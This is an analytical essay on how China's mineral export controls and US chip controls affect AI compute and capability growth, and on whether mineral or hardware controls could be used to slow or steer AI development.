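World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023, and for indium phosphide and yttrium in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that total compute still tripled in 2025, and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute that year as in 2024.

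Those two figures are too imprecise to show whether growth slowed in 2025. If the total went from 1 to 3 during 2025, companies added 2 that year and 2 ÷ 2.7 = 0.74 in 2024. The total at the start of 2024 was then 0.26, and it grew almost fourfold that year, so growth slowed in 2025. But if "tripled" meant 2.8-fold, the same calculation gives threefold growth in 2024 and hardly any slowdown.

Newer figures for individual sites show no sign of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power capacity every ten. Chip output, usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022, is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that just over 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute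 had been sold by the time it was published. In a later report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia alone would ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

Fast growth in compute rules out a large loss from the mineral controls, but not a small one. If shortages had reduced a year's additions by 5%, compute would have grown 3.2-fold instead of 3.3-fold, a difference too small to detect in Epoch's data.

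Other constraints make a hidden loss less likely. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on data centres. If a cluster has to wait a year for its grid connection, transceivers that arrive six months late don't delay it further.

Minerals still matter because some of the items on this list depend on them. Shortages would most likely have an effect through memory, since memory makers do a lot of etching in chambers that need yttrium coatings. Money is a looser constraint for now. Epoch's case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, although the spending of five large American technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

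### How closely does capability follow compute?

Models with similar scores can differ enormously in training compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5.

| Model | Developer | First released | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
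| Grok 3 | xAI, US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute, and easily beat GPT-4 with a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Algorithmic progress explains much of this, meaning better training methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

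Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he also disclosed in the post that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. xAI had used more than 3 × 10²⁶ on Grok 3 almost two years earlier.

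A simple model multiplies the two inputs:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a shortage leaves developers with a fraction s less compute than they would have had, and the gap persists. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, capability arrives late by

Delay = −ln(1 − s) / (ln c + ln a)

With 10% less compute and c = 3.3, the delay is 32 days if algorithms do not improve, 17 days if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and 13 days if it grows sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that put this annual growth at roughly three- to fourfold, while Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). All of these estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some of them by close to a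 factor of ten.

OpenAI's records show that AI progress can track chip supply only loosely. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The world's AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year over that time, or more than twentyfold in total.

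The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. This explanation does not separate the effect of research from that of compute, so it does not show how much restricting hardware would have slowed the improvement.

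Capability rose even when loss did not change. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, and Kaplan's comparison gives them capability scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores only 137. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. Those attempts also use chips, so compute can increase even when loss stays the same.

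### Why compute may matter more than it seems

Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, but the simple model assumes algorithmic efficiency improves independently of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that experiments take up most of AI labs' compute spending. Kaplan, who gives algorithms most of the credit, also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If 10% less compute slowed algorithmic progress by 5%, the 17-day delay would grow to about 26 days after a year and keep growing. The 5% is a guess, because nobody has measured the relationship well.

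Some methods also work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that these probably account for most of the algorithmic gains in pretraining. If so, a developer short of chips would have less compute and would also benefit less from these methods.

Serving models to users competes for the same hardware as training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that serving took 44% of OpenAI's compute. At the start of 2025 the company had around 500,000 accelerators, and a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. Scarce compute, which a mineral shortage did not cause, led OpenAI to train GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

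Labs increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, so serving models also supports research. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. As AI does more of the research, a shortage of chips increasingly limits it in the same way a shortage of researchers would.

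### American chip controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls test whether restricting hardware slows AI much more directly than China's mineral controls do, because they withhold the finished chips. The table compares the two sides' compute using several Epoch AI estimates, including *Huawei Horinger*.

| Measure | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
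|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output, 2026 | Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei: 880,000 | 26 |
| Large data centres | Colossus 2: about 1.2 million H100-equivalents | Huawei Horinger: 81,000 | 14 |
| Spending on compute, 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax and Zhipu combined | Over 10 |

The first row overstates the difference in what each side can use, because Chinese companies also own and rent Nvidia chips. Huawei's output is also uncertain. Using the earlier conversion for the H200, the Institute for Progress estimate is only 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Still, the gap is around tenfold or more by every measure.

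The gap in capability is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026.

The shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean China has caught up. In late 2025 the best Chinese score was already about nine points below the top. The leading models have since improved faster, so a similar gap in points now corresponds to fewer months of progress.

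Chinese models may do particularly well on widely used benchmarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate and the benchmark results could both be accurate, since general benchmarks don't measure hacking.

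The simple model fits the observed lag surprisingly well. With efficiency growing three- to sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be nine to 12 months behind. If copying from stronger models cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, the lag falls to five to six months. The observed average of seven months is close to both estimates, which suggests that compute matters a good deal, even though DeepSeek and Moonshot have achieved so much with little compute.

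### How China worked around the controls

Companies stockpiled before the rules took effect. Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory and also smuggled some in. Epoch AI estimates that 510,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory. The stockpile should be gone by the end of the year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

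Huawei also redesigned its products around the shortage. Its Ascend 950PR apparently uses a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in volume, which gives it half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous chip. Huawei aims it at the stage of running a model where bandwidth matters least. The shortage led to a worse chip with a narrower use, though it did not halt production.

Chinese developers also rented American chips in foreign data centres, which required no imports. Washington moved to restrict the practice only in November 2026.

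Distillation, as the term is now loosely used, means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI thinks it can cut the compute a trailing lab needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to another model. But distilled models can do well on tests and worse elsewhere, and the leading labs could withhold their strongest models.

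Because of all these workarounds, the controls appear less effective than a complete cutoff would be. Chinese labs kept up partly because the United States never fully denied them compute, so their success is weak evidence of what a developer could do without any.

### Slowed or spurred?

Some Chinese developers have said the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, said more recently that the gap with American AI might be widening. Epoch's capability scores did not clearly support his claim at the time, but someone inside a lab may see a shortage coming before it affects finished models.

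The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's chip shortage will worsen as its demand for compute grows. On this reading, the controls have slowed China and will slow it more. Their effect takes years to appear because buyers first use up old stock.

Scarcity may instead have made Chinese labs more efficient and created a market for Chinese chips. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) credits China's open release of models with helping its labs innovate close to the frontier despite their lack of compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

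*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), an early and influential paper, argued that controls on hardware are futile. It showed that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia's H20, which American rules then allowed. Tencent's engineers split the model across many chips and used less precise arithmetic to save memory and time. The paper's conclusion went further than its evidence, because Tencent had bought a permitted chip and the case therefore showed a gap in the rules. The paper also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but its raw processing power is closer to a sixth.

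One weakness of the efficiency argument, as Epoch AI explains, is that American labs can adopt Chinese methods too, especially when Chinese labs publish them. A method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Scarcity may therefore have sped up AI everywhere without bringing China any closer to the lead.

The case that restrictions have spurred Chinese chipmaking is stronger, because Huawei gained customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. Any benefit to China's AI from a stronger chip industry probably won't come until the 2030s.

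The evidence favours a modest slowdown so far. Nobody knows how large the compute gap would have been without the controls, since American companies also had more money to spend. The model suggests that the controls delayed China by about three months if the gap would otherwise have been fivefold instead of tenfold, and caused no delay if it would have been tenfold anyway.

### What this implies for minerals

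Mineral controls would have to remove a lot of hardware to do comparable harm. To set the leading American labs back three months, a shortage would have to cut their compute to 44% to 53% below what they would otherwise have had, again assuming that efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year. The indium phosphide controls removed at most about a fifth of the world's substrate supply for six months, and much less than a fifth of the world's AI compute.

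A severe shortage could harm the leading labs more than China's experience suggests, particularly if it cut into the compute for experiments. Chinese labs could partly make up for lost compute by distilling stronger models, but the leading labs have no stronger model to copy.

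## Could mineral controls be used on purpose to slow or steer AI?

China has never said that it restricted minerals to make AI development slower or safer. But some researchers and campaigners want governments to slow AI, and most of their plans rely on controlling hardware. In principle, one state could withhold minerals from a rival, or several states could use them to enforce a limit on AI that they had agreed on. Minerals would be a poor tool because they are so far up the supply chain from AI. Processed inputs such as laser wafers would work better, and chips and chipmaking machines would work better still.

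### What makes an input governable?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues compared compute with data, algorithms and skilled people on four criteria. An input is detectable if outsiders can see who uses it on a large scale, excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, quantifiable if inspectors can measure it, and concentrated if it has few suppliers. They rated compute high on all four and the other inputs high on none.

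The table applies these criteria to three materials and EUV lithography machines. The ratings for accelerators follow Sastry and colleagues, and the rest are rough judgements.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Low | Medium: traders can relabel and resell it | By weight, but not as compute | High: China makes 99% |
| Yttrium | Low | Medium: users can resell it | By weight, but not as compute | High: China has about 99% of separation capacity |
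| Indium phosphide substrates | Medium: few makers and buyers, but small parcels | Medium: few sellers, but buyers can resell | Roughly, as lasers per wafer | High: two companies make nearly 80% |
| Accelerators | High | High | High: operations per second | High |
| EUV machines | High | High | High: wafers per hour | High: ASML makes them all |

Like chips, these materials have a concentrated supply, but they lack chips' other advantages as a point of control. Their biggest weakness is that inspectors can't work out how much AI training is possible from a quantity of gallium or yttrium, as they can from a stock of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would need about a week for a training run of 10²² operations and two years for one of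 10²⁴. No such calculation is possible for gallium, which was not detectable in Nvidia's A100.

Indium phosphide substrates come closer. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs five transceivers per accelerator and eight lasers per transceiver, or 4 million lasers. A six-inch wafer has room for 140,000 lasers, and if one in ten works, the cluster needs

4,000,000 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 290 wafers

A licensing office could count wafers and estimate how many clusters they would supply. But 290 wafers weigh only about 16 kilograms, so a smuggler could carry them in a suitcase. A telecoms company could also have a legitimate use for the same wafers.

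Unlike minerals such as gallium, chips and the machines that make them could also be monitored or disabled after they are sold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report their location or run only with a valid licence. According to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to halting AI by the campaign group PauseAI, ASML can already disable its chipmaking machines remotely.

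### Who else would be hit?

Data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, according to Sastry and colleagues. Regulators can identify these chips by their design, so a rule can target them without affecting phones, cars and games consoles. A mineral control can't target AI chips alone, because other products use the same metals.

Suppose data centres use a fraction a of the supply of some material. If a cut reduces every user's supply by the same proportion, other users lose (1 − a)/a kilograms for every kilogram that data centres lose. If data centres' suppliers can outbid everyone else, data centres lose nothing until the cut exceeds a fraction 1 − a of the total supply.

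| Material | Data centres' share | Lost by others per kilogram lost by data centres | Cut needed if data centres' suppliers outbid others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 3% | 32 kg | Over 97% |
| Gallium | 10% | 9 kg | Over 90% |
| Indium phosphide substrates | 70% (assumed) | 0.4 kg | Over 30% |

The first two shares are 2030 estimates based on International Energy Agency work, and the gallium figure is an upper limit. A government that wanted to slow AI by cutting off gallium would have to deprive nearly every other user first.

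Those users include hospitals and carmakers. Gadolinium, one of the rare earths that China put under licence in April 2025, is the active ingredient in the dyes that make MRI scans clearer, and lutetium is used in some cancer treatments. BMW has removed rare earths from the main motors of its newest electric cars but still needs them for the small motors that move wipers and windows, according to Tech Policy Press' *China Export Controls Highlight EU's Rare Earth Dependence in AI Race*.

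Licensing could reduce this harm, since officials can approve a hospital supplier and refuse a laser maker. But they would have to know what every buyer's customers make. AI suppliers would also pay approved buyers many times the normal price for the material, and some buyers would resell it.

### Existing chips keep working

A mineral cutoff affects only new hardware, and installed chips take several years to wear out. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but 100,000 installed H100s could in theory finish a run of that size in under three hours. Their draft treaty would therefore require governments to find existing chips and move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

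Better algorithms would also keep raising capability. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, stopping all new hardware would leave efficiency as the only source of growth:

ln 3 ÷ (ln 3.3 + ln 3) ≈ 0.48

Progress would continue at about half its former pace, and would probably slow further over time because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, for the same reason.

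Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, were more optimistic about stopping hardware alone. They suggested that a worldwide halt to AI chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research, depending on how soon governments acted. They wrote in July 2025, and the world has installed a great deal of compute since. Even if they were right then, a mineral cutoff would stop less production than the halt they described, because factories could continue with stocks, scrap and smuggled metal.

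### The supplier is also a competitor

China is the only country that could withhold most of these minerals, and its companies are trying to build the same AI as the American labs. If it cut off only the United States, its own labs would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This suggests that a Chinese cutoff could hold back the most advanced AI by only roughly six months, because Chinese labs would then take the lead. The delay could be somewhat longer, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and would have less to copy.

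China would have to restrict its own labs too before anyone believed it was trying to make AI safer. Even then, openly trying to slow civilian AI would be harder to defend under trade law than controlling military goods, given that China lost the WTO case over its earlier quotas.

If China and the United States agreed on a limit, they would have better tools than minerals. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would track each new chip from the factory onwards, refuse sales to countries outside the agreement by default, and allow a cap on yearly production. Sastry and colleagues note that a similar cap would raise prices without letting governments choose who gets the chips. They also describe a reserve, in which governments would buy most new AI chips and release them gradually. Chipmakers would still get paid, so they would have a reason to build factories. A limit on gallium would have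 the same drawbacks as the cap, and its effect on AI companies might be too small to notice.

### Has anyone proposed it?

No known proposal would restrict gallium, yttrium or rare earths to slow AI for safety reasons. Barnett and colleagues come closest, with one line in a list of possible measures that suggests restricting "material inputs (e.g., silicon wafers)" for advanced chips. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring "key inputs to chip production", but their example is EUV machines. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny large numbers of advanced chips to countries that haven't accepted international safeguards. The paper lists wafers, design software, EUV machines and optics as the chokepoints in today's export controls. PauseAI's list is similar and adds photoresist.

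The United States and its allies control most of these chokepoints. That may reflect where the authors live, but applying the four criteria would also lead to this choice. People who write about minerals and AI usually worry instead that supply will be interrupted. *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction* (Bradshaw and Munro, 2025), for example, discusses how to keep the materials flowing.

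In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They compare chips with the main ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and would also control the components used to make chips. Their case does not extend well to minerals, because their aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small rogue states. Such groups would buy or steal finished chips, so a gallium embargo would not stop them.

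The comparison with uranium also weakens the case for mineral controls. Sastry and colleagues compare raw materials to uranium ore and chipmaking to processing that ore. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on enrichment, the later step that determines how quickly a country could build a bomb. Uranium is also the explosive material, so a bomb needs a known minimum amount, and its radiation can be detected at a border. Gallium has neither property. Even with uranium, buying up the ore only delayed the Soviet bomb.

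The AI clause in China's October 2025 notice is the closest a government has come to using mineral controls to slow or steer AI, but it was a security rule rather than a plan to slow AI.

### Where minerals could work

The strongest argument for using mineral controls is that China already has them. Many proposals for limiting AI depend on chips that can count their own operations, which don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By contrast, a Chinese official can hold up an export licence immediately and release it a week later, without destroying anything.

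China can also target particular industries by restricting the materials they need. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that China's bans on niche metals were meant to severely harm strategic industries rather than disrupt commodity markets or the whole American economy. Carnegie expected each round of bans to do more damage than the last.

Indium phosphide substrates suit this approach best, and restricting them might steer AI as well as slow it. A finished model can often run on a single rack connected by copper, so a shortage of the lasers made on these substrates would restrict large training clusters more than everyday use. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would similarly let inspectors limit the connections between chips so that a data centre could run models but not train them. A laser shortage would be much cruder, because companies would decide where to use the lasers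 they had, and many would put training first.

China couldn't do this alone, however, because the largest substrate maker, Sumitomo Electric, is Japanese. China would need Japan's cooperation, or it would have to stop selling indium to Japanese refiners, who could get the small amounts needed from South Korea and from scrap.

Threatening to cut off mineral exports might achieve more than actually doing so. If China and the United States signed an agreement to limit AI, China would worry that the Americans, with far more chips, would break it. China could punish a violation quickly by stopping rare-earth exports. The wide collateral damage would be an advantage here, because closed car factories would put pressure on Washington much faster than a shortage of lasers. The threat is believable because China has already used rare earths to get one American technology rule suspended. The threat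 would be less useful against a secret violation, which China would have to detect first.

### What the United States and its allies hold

China depends on foreign materials too. To make chip wafers, manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles lined with extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut the mines in September 2024. They reopened within weeks, and stockpiles prevented a chip shortage, so nobody knows what a long closure would do. An American export ban would hit China's solar industry first, because solar manufacturers there use far more of these crucibles than chipmakers do.

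Helium gives the United States less leverage because China buys most of its supply from Qatar and Russia. The US government also sold its helium reserve in 2024.

Restricting Japan's photoresist exports would probably be the strongest of these controls. Photoresist usually keeps for less than a year, so Chinese chipmakers can't stockpile enough to last through a long cutoff. It is also much more directly tied to chipmaking than gallium is. But it is used to make phone chips as well as AI chips, so restricting it would have a milder form of the same targeting problem.

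Some supply chains leave China and then return to it. When China's yttrium exports to Japan collapsed, for example, Mitsui Kinzoku's Chinese customers lost a supplier of coating material.

### Would mutual dependence prevent a cutoff?

Events in autumn 2025 suggest that mutual dependence doesn't stop governments from using these measures, but may make the measures short-lived. Within about six weeks, Washington had suspended its new blacklist rule and Beijing had suspended its new rare-earth rules. Each side had shown that it could hurt the other, and neither wanted to risk greater harm.

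This balance may not last. China's leverage over AI hardware will probably fade between 2027 and the early 2030s, as new plants open elsewhere. A government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it early, especially if it also believes its rival is about to pull ahead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders who fear a rival's breakthrough may take preventive action.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states already deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, because each could sabotage the other's projects. Its ladder of escalation starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, with threats against assets unrelated to AI at the top. A rare-earth cutoff that closed car factories would arguably belong on that top rung, though it is far less violent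 than a missile strike. It would also be too slow for an emergency, because a lab close to a breakthrough already has its chips, and a shortage of yttrium would affect it months later, if at all.

Repeated cutoffs would push both countries to build their own supply chains. Bradshaw and Munro warn that this could split the world into rival blocs with separate AI industries, and that new mines and refineries could become targets for hackers. They mention an Australian rare-earth company that suffered a cyberattack after divesting from China. Domestic chipmaking is already weakening hardware controls, but the controls still have some effect, since Huawei's AI chip output is only about 4% of Nvidia's. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* overstates the problem when it argues that these controls already fail. It cites China's SMIC,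 which was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones within a year of tighter American rules. Ansari also thinks that the period in which concentrated chipmaking makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter. If each bloc could make advanced chips without the other, neither could enforce a limit on AI by withholding supplies, and any agreement would have to depend on inspectors inside data centres.
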